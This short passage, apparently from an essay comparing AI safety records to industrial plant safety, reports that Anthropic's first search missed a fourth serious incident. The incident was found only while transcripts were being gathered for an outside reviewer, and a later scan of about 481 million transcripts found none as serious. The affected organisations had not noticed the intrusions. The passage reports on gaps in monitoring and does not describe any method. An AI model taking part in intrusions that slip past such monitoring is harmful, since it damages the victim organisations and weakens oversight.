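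Successes mostly go unrecorded, because a relief valve that opens in time seldom leads to a public inquiry. Some failures go unrecorded too. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and staff found it in August only because they were collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few plant operators could search their records so thoroughly. Victims may not notice an intrusion either. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it reached had not detected anything.
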